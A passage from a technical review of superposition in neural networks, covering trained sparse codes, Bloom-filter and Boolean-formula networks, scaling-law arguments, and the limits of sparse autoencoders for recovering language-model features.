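The network trained on fourth-power error can therefore handle any four active features, and the random code any three. In the network trained on squared error, the worst feature cannot be detected reliably even when it is the only one active, as we would expect if the network ignores half of the features. The interference ratio R is about 19 for this network and within 2% of its minimum of 1 for both the fourth-power network and random directions.

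The advantage over random directions comes from training the code. When Borobia and colleagues froze a random code and trained only the decoder, the frontier was 2.88, slightly below the 3.11 of an untrained code. Training the code and decoder together raised it to 4.47.

These results can be compared with design theory at several sizes. If each feature has w neurons and any two features share at most one neuron, thresholding the sum of a feature's neurons works for up to w − 1 active features, the same number that the all-on decoder is guaranteed to handle. The last column of the next table gives the largest w − 1 that the Johnson bound permits. These values were calculated for this report, and codes that reach them may not exist at the larger sizes.

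| Neurons | Features | Frontier, random directions | Frontier, trained | Most active features with overlap at most one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 3.16 | 4.49 | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.43 | 6.02 | 6 |
| 200 | 400 | 6.24 | 8.04 | 9 |
| 400 | 800 | 8.91 | 10.51 | 13 |

At 50 and 100 neurons, the trained codes handle as many active features as the design limit allows. At 200 and 400, they handle fewer. Their advantage over random directions also shrinks, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every size for the same 50,000 steps and do not know whether the larger networks would catch up with more training.

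A ReLU layer trained this way doesn't clearly identify more active features than a good linear readout of the same code. This went against their prediction that the network's own outputs, with a threshold, would identify the active features over a wider range than any linear readout. With four active features, the network was right on 84% of inputs and the best linear readout on 98.5%. With five, the network was right on 74.5% and the readout on 29%, so both are unreliable there. In a later comparison with tuned thresholds, the two were about equal at this size.

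### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to identify which features are present without reporting their values. The task imitates the last step of a language model, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in a vocabulary much larger than the model's width. The input is a sum of the embeddings of k random tokens, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network has to give these k tokens equal probability and all others zero, regardless of the multipliers.

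The network has one ReLU layer with a residual connection. After training, the weights from tokens to neurons again formed two groups, and the large ones gave every token a seemingly random binary codeword. The weights from neurons back to tokens had exactly the same pattern, but were negative where the token-to-neuron weights were large and positive.

Gibson's explanation uses the residual connection to turn addition into OR.

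1. Each position in a codeword receives the sum of the contributions from all the active tokens that use it.
2. The ReLU layer subtracts whatever exceeds a fixed level c, since z − ReLU(z − c) is the smaller of z and c. If every single contribution is at least c, all positions used by an active token end up at the same value.
3. Each token's score is a weighted sum over the positions, and it is highest when the token's whole codeword is on. This is the all-on decoder from group testing.

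The network's mistakes fit this explanation. On most inputs, it divided the probability almost equally among the k correct tokens. On rare inputs, it gave an extra token about the same share, and the active tokens together covered that token's whole codeword. Tokens with one uncovered neuron all received similarly small probabilities. When Gibson activated more than k tokens, the network usually still divided the probability equally among them.

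Errors should also fall quickly as such a network gets wider. A Bloom filter with codewords of the best length needs only about 1.44*k* more neurons to halve its false-positive rate, whereas a linear readout of nearly orthogonal directions needs twice as many neurons to halve the squared interference. Gibson derives the faster rate from the designed network, and the detailed results for the trained one do not include a comparison of widths.

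Small overlaps are usually preferred, but in the Bloom filter large overlaps are better on an individual input. Active tokens that share many neurons cover fewer neurons in total, so they cause fewer false positives. Across the whole vocabulary, small overlaps are still better.

The network's large weights vary in size, although the total weight on each token's codeword is roughly the same. Equal totals are a weighted form of equal codeword length, and the task requires them because all active tokens must get the same score. But the scores Gibson calculated from these totals vary too much to produce the network's nearly uniform probabilities, so this explanation is incomplete.

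Gibson also leaves open how the density of the learned codewords compares with the Bloom optimum, at which half of the neurons stay off. The experiment therefore supports the decoding method from group testing but does not test its prediction for codeword length. Gibson's network would test that prediction more fairly than Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, because the Bloom formula describes its task.

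### Dependence on the task and the loss

Both experiments use a single hidden layer and synthetic inputs. The input features are equally common, and they are independent except that Gibson's task fixes the number of active tokens. Real features differ in frequency and often occur together, and either difference could make unequal codewords better.

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, as Braun's network did, the codeword lengths, the weights and the other main results barely changed. With only 50 dimensions, the error was less evenly spread over the features (0.20 instead of 0.03 on their measure). With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions, the same measure was 0.06, which suggests superposition, but they did not examine the codewords. For a network of that size, the Johnson bound limits each codeword to 16 neurons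 if no two codewords share more than one. Counting the neurons in each codeword would test whether codeword length follows the design limit at a second network size, since researchers have measured it at only one.

The dependence on the loss is harder to dismiss, since the same network learned no shared code when trained on the same data with squared error. But a shared code does not require fourth powers. Gibson obtained one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability distribution is from the correct one, and language models train on a closely related loss. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which a network learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. One absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network shared its neurons between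 features and used a ReLU at each output to remove the resulting negative errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim overlooked this 2022 experiment when they wrote that no trained examples of computation in superposition existed until very recently.

Shi and colleagues conclude that small trained networks can show how a mechanism works, but that the solutions those networks learn depend on the architecture and the loss. Gibson thinks the result makes it less surprising that a narrow language model can output accurate probabilities over a large vocabulary, but sees no evidence that language models use Bloom filters to do so.

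## Networks trained on Boolean formulas

The networks with sparse binary codes only had to report or identify features. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on Boolean formulas such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), where each variable is true (1) or false (0). Each AND term is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. Because researchers choose the formula, they know which variables share a clause and can check whether the weights group them in the same way.

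Under Adler and colleagues' feature-channel hypothesis, each clause has its own codeword, a set of neurons, as in the hand-built network with twelve ANDs on nine neurons. All variables in the clause have positive weights to these neurons, which have a negative bias. The idea comes from a hand-built design in Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Later experiments tested whether ordinary training also produces it. Adler and colleagues needed only the signs of the weights to look for codewords.

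### Eight clauses on sixteen neurons

Their main example has 16 variables, which they paired at random into eight clauses. The network has 16 ReLU neurons and one output. It trained on 30,000 random inputs with two to six true variables each, and the formula was true for about half of them. Three of the learned codewords are:

| Clause | Neurons in its codeword |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
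| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

When x₃ and x₁₁ are both true, six neurons each receive two positive contributions, enough to overcome the negative bias. When x₃ and x₄ are true, the formula is false because they belong to different clauses. Their codewords share only neurons 0 and 4, so the output receives a much weaker positive signal.

These codewords alone are not enough to guarantee correct answers on all the training inputs. They share two or three neurons, and with that much overlap the condition (k − 1)λ < w, which guarantees correct answers in hand-built networks, holds only for inputs with up to two true variables, while the training inputs had up to six.

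The network makes up for this with neurons that have a negative output weight. Adler and colleagues call these neurons negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is false, and they call neurons with a positive output weight positive witnesses. The two variables of a clause tend to have weights of opposite sign on a negative witness. For example, neuron 3's weights from x₃ and x₁₁, which form a clause, have opposite signs and largely cancel when the clause is true. Its weights from x₃ and x₄ are both positive, so it becomes active and lowers the output when these two are true.

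### Recovering the formula from the weights

The two kinds of neuron make it possible to read the formula from the first layer alone. The variables of a clause have similar weights on positive witnesses and opposite weights on negative ones, so their weights have similar absolute values on both. Adler and colleagues therefore paired each variable with the one whose absolute weights correlated best with its own.

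They tested this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. With enough training data, the method almost always recovered the whole formula. The method needed about as much data as the network needed to answer new inputs correctly, so the pairing appears when the network learns the rule.

The method relies on knowing what to look for. Each input was a single variable, and each variable belonged to exactly one two-variable clause. When Adler and colleagues mixed the variables with a fixed matrix before passing them to the network, the weights looked random until the researchers multiplied them by the same matrix. Nobody knows the equivalent matrix in advance for the middle layers of a language model.

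### Sharing neurons without a shortage

The trained network spread each of the eight clauses over several shared neurons, although eight neurons, one per clause, would have been enough. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes without overlap, but they did not test this explanation.

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, found the opposite on similar formulas. Each trained neuron lined up with a single clause, although many other networks fit the training data perfectly. They also proved that the networks that fit the data with the smallest weights are exactly those aligned with clauses. The number of possible codes therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

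Bronstein and colleagues used convex networks, in which hidden ReLU neurons can only raise the output. This rules out negative witnesses, so nothing can correct the false signals that overlapping codewords cause. The inputs were also uniformly random, so about half of the variables were true instead of a few. Either difference could favour private neurons.

### Codes in other tasks

Adler and colleagues found related codes for other kinds of formula. For ANDs of ORs, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), the network learned to detect pairs in which both variables are false, and any such pair made the output false. The researchers had expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. The two methods are logically equivalent, but in the one the network learned, the hidden neurons again compute ANDs.

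In another task, a network with 128 neurons was trained to output whether its 128 input bits contained four ones in a row. Each example had six ones within a stretch of eight positions. A run of four can start at 125 positions, and for each of these, about 12.8 positive witnesses on average had positive weights on all four bits. Adler and colleagues treated the witnesses for each position as its codeword and built a decoder that reports a run when its whole codeword is sufficiently active, much like the all-on decoder from group testing. The decoder found the exact set of runs in 83% of examples, although the network was never given their positions during training.

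The published averages do not clearly show that this code is regular. Codewords averaging 12.8 neurons, drawn at random from the 70 neurons that take part in the code, would share 2.33 neurons on average, and the measured average is 2.35. Codeword lengths have a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with about 3.2 for a random table with the same number of entries. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network was far more regular. The difference may come from the task, because neighbouring runs share three of their four inputs, so their codewords can hardly be independent.

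### Errors near one clause per neuron

To find out when such codes fail, Adler and colleagues kept the number of variables at 32 and increased the number of four-variable clauses from 2 to 64. They tested networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons, training ten on different random formulas for each setting. The false inputs were difficult because each contained three of the four variables of some clause. For all three network sizes, training error began to rise when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

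They also counted how often a positive witness had positive weights from all four variables of a clause. With 64 neurons and four clauses, this happened on about 14 neurons per clause. About half of the neurons are positive witnesses and about half of the weights are positive, so chance would give about 32/16 = 2 neurons per clause. The count fell as clauses were added but was still above chance at 64 clauses.

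Formulas with one negated variable per clause are a good control. In networks trained on them, the common pattern was three positive weights and a negative one on the negated variable, while four positive weights were about as frequent as chance predicts. The signs of the weights therefore depend on the formula, not just on a general preference for positive weights.

Adler and colleagues explain the rise in error by a lack of room for codewords. With n neurons, v variables and F clauses, their argument is:

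1. About n/2 neurons are positive witnesses, and each has about v/2 positive weights. Together they have nv/4 positive weights.
2. One neuron of a codeword needs four positive weights, so there is room for nv/16 such patterns if no two use the same weight.
3. Each clause therefore gets about nv/(16F) neurons.

For 32 variables, this is 2n/F, which equals 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons. The measured counts were close to 2 in that case, and error began to rise when clauses had fewer than about 1.5 to 2 neurons each.

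### Why this is not a combinatorial limit

The formula describes the trained networks fairly well, but it does not show that more clauses cannot fit. With equal numbers of clauses and neurons, a simple solution without error assigns each clause its own neuron, with weights of 1 from its four variables, weights of 0 from the others and a bias of −3. The neuron is active exactly when the clause is true. The formula excludes this solution only because it assumes that half of the weights are positive, which is a property of the networks that training found.

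The formula is also not an upper bound on the number of patterns. Random signs give each clause n/32 neurons, regardless of the number of clauses. With 32 variables and 64 clauses, the formula also gives n/32, and with more clauses it gives fewer neurons than random signs do. This happens because a positive weight can serve several clauses that contain the same variable, but step 2 counts it only once. Adler and colleagues mention that they ignore this overlap, but with 64 clauses each variable appears in eight on average.

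The assumption that half of the neurons are negative does not hold for every task. When a network with 32 neurons had to compute three formulas at once, only three or four neurons were negative for all outputs. The timing of changes during training is also evidence against a simple link between codewords and accuracy. In a network trained on a formula with four clauses, the codewords on positive witnesses stopped growing early, while the error was still high. The error disappeared only after the negative witnesses had changed their patterns.

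All the networks in the scaling experiment had 32 variables, for which the number of neurons and the room for positive weights predict the same onset of errors. Changing the number of variables would test the two explanations directly. If room for positive weights is the limit, errors should begin when nv/(16F) = 2, or F = nv/32, which is two clauses per neuron with 64 variables. If they still began at one clause per neuron, the number of neurons would be a better explanation.

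The networks also failed well before they ran out of space to store the formula. There are 35,960 possible clauses of four variables, and specifying 32 of them takes about 367 bits. A network with 32 neurons has 1,089 weights and biases, so it needs to store only about a third of a bit in each. The ratio is similar at the onset of error for 16 and 64 neurons. Adler and Shavit's theoretical limit allows the number of features to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, but the number of clauses at which errors began grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. The limit has an unknown constant and applies to networks that output every feature separately, so it does not predict when errors should begin here, but it also gives no reason to expect them at one clause per neuron.

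### The same weights on more neurons

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that crowding causes errors, because they changed the amount of crowding directly. They trained eight neurons on eight clauses of four variables, replaced each neuron with two that split its inputs between them, and continued training. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same.

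| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, variables of a clause kept together | 99.4% |

The best result required knowing the formula, so the random division is the fairer comparison. Dividing a neuron at random keeps all four variables of a clause together on one of the new neurons only about one time in eight. With eight original neurons, the chance that this never happens is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Accuracy still rose by ten percentage points, even though about a third of the clauses had no neuron that received all their variables.

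Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights but without separate inputs did worse in most comparisons, so dividing the inputs matters as well as adding neurons. The benefit stopped growing beyond about 16 clauses for eight original neurons. These results support the claim that interference limits accuracy, but they don't confirm the packing formula. Eight neurons could have computed the eight clauses perfectly, so the 78.7% is due to training rather than capacity.

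### A dense code for every pair

A network can also learn ANDs without giving each one a small codeword. *Compressed Computation* describes networks trained so that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. Exactly three inputs were active at a time, and the main network had 1,000 ReLU neurons for its 4,950 pairs. The loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two active inputs, because otherwise the many inactive pairs would have dominated it.

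Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, and its weights took only two values. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern to which inputs had which value. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights from those two inputs. The next table shows the activations of each class with a bias of 0.05 when no other input is active.

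| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout adds the two outer columns, subtracts the two middle ones and multiplies by 4. The result is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over hundreds of neurons reduces it. With three active inputs, the same combination is still correct on average if the multiplier is 3.8.

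With these values, each neuron also works like a group test with its result reversed, because it is active only when none of the active inputs is among the quarter that have a negative weight on it. If all three active inputs have the positive weight, the neuron's activation is 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. A single negative weight reduces it to 0.05 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0. Group testing works best when about half of the tests are positive, which here requires each input to have a negative weight on about 206 of the 1,000 neurons. The learned number is about 250. The closeness of these numbers could be a coincidence. Measuring the share of negative weights in networks trained with two or five active inputs would show whether that share follows the theory.

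### Dense and sparse weights at the same size

*Compressed Computation* explains the dense solution by comparing it with the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, which uses weights of 0 and 1. A dense layer has more noise on each neuron, but each AND can average over many more neurons. The estimated variance of a readout is of order k²/n for the dense layer and k/(√n (log F)²) for the sparse one, where F is the number of inputs. The dense layer should therefore be better when k is below about √n/(log F)².

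For 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, this limit is 1.5 with natural logarithms, but the network had three active inputs. The asymptotic argument therefore does not explain the result at this size. The formula for the sparse construction also connects each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs here, which is not sparse.

Dense weights still have a lower error in a direct calculation. With its best connection probability, about 0.1, and rescaled averages, the sparse layer has a mean squared error of about 0.014 under the same weighting of cases. Each pair then shares only about ten neurons. The two-valued dense weights give an error of about 0.005. The difference narrows to roughly a factor of two if the sparse layer reads all four classes of neuron. Weight decay may also favour dense weights because it penalises a computation less when it is spread over many small weights.

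The exact weights matter less than having many neurons contribute. Training only the readout, with the first layer frozen at random values, increased the loss by only a constant factor. The learned code remained dense even when there were enough neurons for each AND to have its own. But it depended on sparse inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks only added the two inputs to each AND, and others left the first layer almost unchanged.

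### Recognizing pairs by cancellation

Suppose a network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names and must recognize the eight valid combinations. Six neurons can do this if each codeword consists of three neurons and any two codewords share at most two. Each neuron adds its inputs and has a bias of −1. A valid combination activates three neurons and an invalid one at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. With F valid combinations, this design needs 2 log₂ F neurons if F is a power of two. A yes-or-no task can also have a solution without codewords.

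Cancellation needs only two neurons for any F. The first names get the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each matching last name gets the opposite score. If s is the sum of the two scores, valid combinations have s = 0, so ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) are both zero. For every other combination, one of them is positive, so the network can reject it. The weights must be precise enough to distinguish F scores, so the information about the pairs is in the exact weights rather than in the choice of neurons.

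In a 2026 experiment, a trained network with six neurons used both methods. Some neurons responded to valid names, as in the codeword design, and others worked in pairs to detect invalid names by cancellation. The negative witnesses of Adler and colleagues use a similar cancellation, with opposite weights for the two variables of a clause. Cancellation alone could not have solved their task, because other variables could be true alongside a true clause and disturb the sum. Cancellation also doesn't identify which pair was present, so a later layer that uses this information would need something like codewords.

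### When training produces sparse codewords

The number of ANDs that use each input seems to matter. In Adler and Shavit's hand-built design, an AND gets its own codeword if each of its inputs is in at most about F′^(1/4) ANDs, where F′ is the total number of ANDs. For eight clauses this limit is 1.7, and each variable is in one clause. For all pairs of 100 inputs the limit is 8.4, but each input is in 99 pairs. The limit ignores constant factors, but 99 is far enough above 8.4 that a dense code is not surprising.

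The ReLU network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fits the same pattern, since each of its inputs mattered for one output and had a sparse codeword. But networks do not always learn shared codewords when each input has few uses. Bronstein and colleagues' formulas also used each variable once, and the neurons of the networks trained on them specialized in single clauses.

The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. The all-pairs network had 1,000 separate readout weights for every AND, while the formula networks had to combine all clauses into one answer. The all-pairs network was also trained with weight decay, which Adler and colleagues do not mention using. Shi and colleagues also regard the conditions under which training finds such codes as an open problem. Training the all-pairs network on only a few pairs per input, with everything else unchanged, would show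 whether sparse codewords appear as the number of uses falls.

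## Measurements on language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so any test of the theory starts from a guess about some of them, such as the tokens in the vocabulary or the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. If a prediction fails, either the theory or the guess could be wrong.

Most of these tests use the residual stream, a list of activations that every layer takes as input and adds its output to. Its length is n, the number of dimensions that the features share.

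### Token overlaps and model size

In its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the final residual stream with a direction stored for that token. Vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens, while the residual stream usually has a few thousand dimensions at most, so these directions cannot all be orthogonal.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this overlap helps explain why larger models predict text better. Loss, a model's average prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow. When features greatly outnumber the n dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be much below 1/n, and well-spread directions come close to that value. For a fixed number of features, the total squared error from interference is therefore proportional to 1/n, so doubling the width n halves it.

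They tested the argument on a version of Elhage and colleagues' storage network with 10,240 features. Changing the weight decay made the network store either every feature or only the most common ones. When it stored all of them, the loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When it dropped the rare features, the loss tracked the total frequency of the dropped features and was a power of the width only if the feature frequencies followed a power law.

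They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. Every token had a direction of substantial length, so the models were not dropping rare tokens. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/n, although the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. For the loss, they fitted

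L = C/n^γ + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width, and found γ = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

### Other explanations for the exponent

The argument predicts an exponent near 1, but several other explanations would also predict it. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the match does not show which mechanism is responsible.

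The overlap measurement is weak evidence because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/n. In the toy networks, the overlaps between common features varied less than those between random directions, which shows an effect of training. Comparing the variation in output layers with that of random directions would be more informative than the mean.

Raw overlaps can also greatly overstate the interference that affects predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 for the small version applies to both. It implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.07, more than 50 times 1/768, so the token directions must share a large common component. This component does not affect the predicted probabilities, because adding the same vector to every direction changes every score equally.

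Wider models are also deeper. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows with width n as n^2.52. The parameter count is roughly proportional to n² times the depth, so depth grows as about n^0.52. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to width and another to depth. If the two parts were equally large, the loss would fall with width at an exponent of about 0.76. The exponent fitted by Liu and colleagues therefore mixes the effects of width and depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* separates them for the Pythia models, but it fixes both exponents in advance and describes the evidence for them as less conclusive because the models span a limited range of sizes.

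The fit is also flexible. It has 18 parameters, 16 of which are values of L₀, one for each combination of four model families and four collections of text. Other theories predict an inverse-width law without superposition, for example by treating a wide network as an average over many noisy parts.

Toy networks do not always give an exponent of 1 either. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found 1.30 ± 0.01 in a related network. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the inverse-width law holds only above a critical width, where the loss grows roughly as the square of the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found a loss roughly proportional to that number. Measuring this dependence in a language model would be a sharper test, but researchers cannot set the number of active features there. They could more easily train models of the same width and depth while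 pushing their token directions closer together or further apart.

### Sparse autoencoders as one-step decoders

To read features from the residual stream, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder. It computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where the entries of z, called latents, are its estimates of feature values, and the columns of D are its estimates of feature directions. Training reduces the error between ĥ and h while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero. The encoder has the same form as the one-step ReLU decoder from compressed sensing theory, but it has to learn the code matrix as well as decode it.

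Sparse coding uses the same kind of dictionary D but, like basis pursuit, solves an optimization problem for every input. An autoencoder learns one fast rule and applies it to all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortized inference and calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that the amortisation gap cannot be zero if two or more features can be active and there are more features than dimensions, even when compressed sensing guarantees that exact recovery is possible. The three directions at 120 degrees show why. If feature values are nonnegative and at most two features are active, h uniquely determines those values. Suppose latent 1 computes ReLU(⟨e, h⟩ + b) and should always equal the value of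 feature 1.

1. If feature 1 is active alone with value t, the latent must return t for every positive t. This requires ⟨e, a₁⟩ = 1 and b = 0.
2. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the latent must still return 1, so ⟨e, a₂⟩ = 0. The same argument gives ⟨e, a₃⟩ = 0.
3. The three directions add up to zero, so the three inner products must too. But they add up to 1.

The theorem concerns exact values on every allowed input, so it does not show how large the gap is in practice. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. They scored each method by the correlation between estimated and true feature values. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the values, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoder. When they trained encoders directly on the true values, adding a hidden layer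 of 1,024 units raised the correlation by about 0.1.

They also trained three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o write a description of each latent and had a second copy use that description to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

| Encoder | Average active latents | Relative squared error | Median interpretability score |
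|---|---|---|---|
| One step (sparse autoencoder) | 36 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 31 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| 100 optimization steps | 19 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer was better than the autoencoder on all three measures. The optimization method had a slightly higher error but used only about half as many latents, so the table does not show which of the two decodes better. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned the optimization method for this scale. Vompa's tests of iterative decoders on language model activations also gave mixed results.

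Judging by the theorems, a better decoder may be possible at this size. For random directions and features that are 0 or 1, one ReLU step is guaranteed to work on 99% of inputs only when at most six features are active, while 36 are active in the autoencoder. Basis pursuit would need only about 300 of the 768 dimensions to recover 36. However, the guarantee for one step is conservative, and the count of 36 comes from the autoencoder itself.

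Borobia and colleagues found a related limit in each of their 40 published matrices. Once enough features are active, at least one feature can no longer be detected reliably with a linear threshold. The number of active features at which this happens ranges from 13 to 45 across the matrices. The autoencoders for Pythia-160m in this collection are above this range, with 64 active latents on every input. The limit is a worst case for a single feature, so detection may still be reliable on typical inputs.

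### A framework for recovering features

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines sparse decoding with a theory of why it should find meaningful features. The theory draws on identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden causes behind them. Its results show that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify inputs represents these causes as a linear mixture. Compressed sensing can then separate the mixture if few causes are active at once. The last step is to measure how well people can interpret the result, since nobody knows the true causes.

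In the 2025 preprint, Klindt and colleagues tested whether representations are additive. They added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its activations for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the resemblance was clearly above a baseline for activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This supports the linear representation hypothesis for images.

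In one study of word vectors from before today's language models, people had to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time for groups based on the original vectors and 71% for groups based on sparse codes. Sparse codes are easier to interpret, but this does not show that they match the features a model uses.

The theory also requires strong assumptions. The network's task must depend on every hidden cause, and the network must preserve enough information to recover them all. The standard guarantees of compressed sensing apply to a decoder that is given the feature directions, but an autoencoder has to learn them.

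### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any features. For example, it could have two latents for each neuron, ReLU(hᵢ) and ReLU(−hᵢ). Their difference is always hᵢ, so the reconstruction has no error, whatever the features are. About half of these latents are active on every input, so a strict limit on active latents would rule this solution out. This leaves open whether sparsity also rules out all other wrong solutions.

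*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse dictionary learning can fail to recover the true features, even when they are so rare that they almost always appear alone. If there are more latents than features, some solutions have zero reconstruction error although none of their latents matches a true feature.

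Training can also stop at a bad solution. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One latent responds equally to both and always outputs (1/2, 1/2), while a second latent never activates. The reconstruction is wrong for both features, but small changes to the weights do not reduce the error, so gradient descent gets stuck. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions exist for every way of grouping features that an encoder can produce. Restarting inactive latents during training can help, and it lowered the final loss of an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

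Another problem arises when some features are special cases of others, as when a model represents both "dog" and several breeds. An autoencoder can learn one latent for border collies and another for all other breeds, so the latent that appears to represent "dog" does not activate for border collies. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. Tang and colleagues show that hierarchies of concepts naturally allow such solutions.

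Even an autoencoder with the right directions can return the wrong feature values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions are an optimal solution for an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share their weights. In their example of three directions at 120 degrees, the features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

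Superposition and the decoder each cause part of this error. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same h as the original values, and no decoder can recover the missing 0.3 from each feature. But a decoder that searched for the sparsest nonnegative answer would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which still includes the second feature, while the single ReLU step loses it. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact when features are so rare that only one is active at a time and their directions have no positive overlaps.

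### What nearly random directions can achieve

Tang and colleagues measured how often these failures occur on artificial data with known feature directions. They generated data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine above 0.95 with it. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents on each input, found 85% of the features. Standard ReLU autoencoders found none. Their best cosine for each feature averaged 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for the same number of random directions.

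*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a much more crowded code, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Three other types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost no features. One of them, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. It matched only three features with a cosine above 0.8, although it had found 85% of the features in Tang and colleagues' less crowded test.

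When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This setting is more realistic but very hard. By the phase-transition formula, basis pursuit with nonnegative values could recover only about 16 active features in 100 dimensions, even given all the directions, and the average input had 20. The failures therefore do not show that an autoencoder would miss features in a code that sparse optimization can decode.

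Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores can detect such failures in a language model. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, kept the encoder fixed at random values, or allowed each decoder direction to move only slightly from its random starting point. With 160 active latents on average, the restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as the fully trained ones:

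| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. However, the directions that could move slightly were less random than they may seem. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so each direction could move a long way towards a feature. Directions that stay fixed are a stricter comparison.

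### Evidence of error correction

Hand-built networks that compute in superposition need to remove interference between layers. If language models do the same, a small disturbance in a random direction should have little effect on later layers, while one along a feature's direction should have more. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models.

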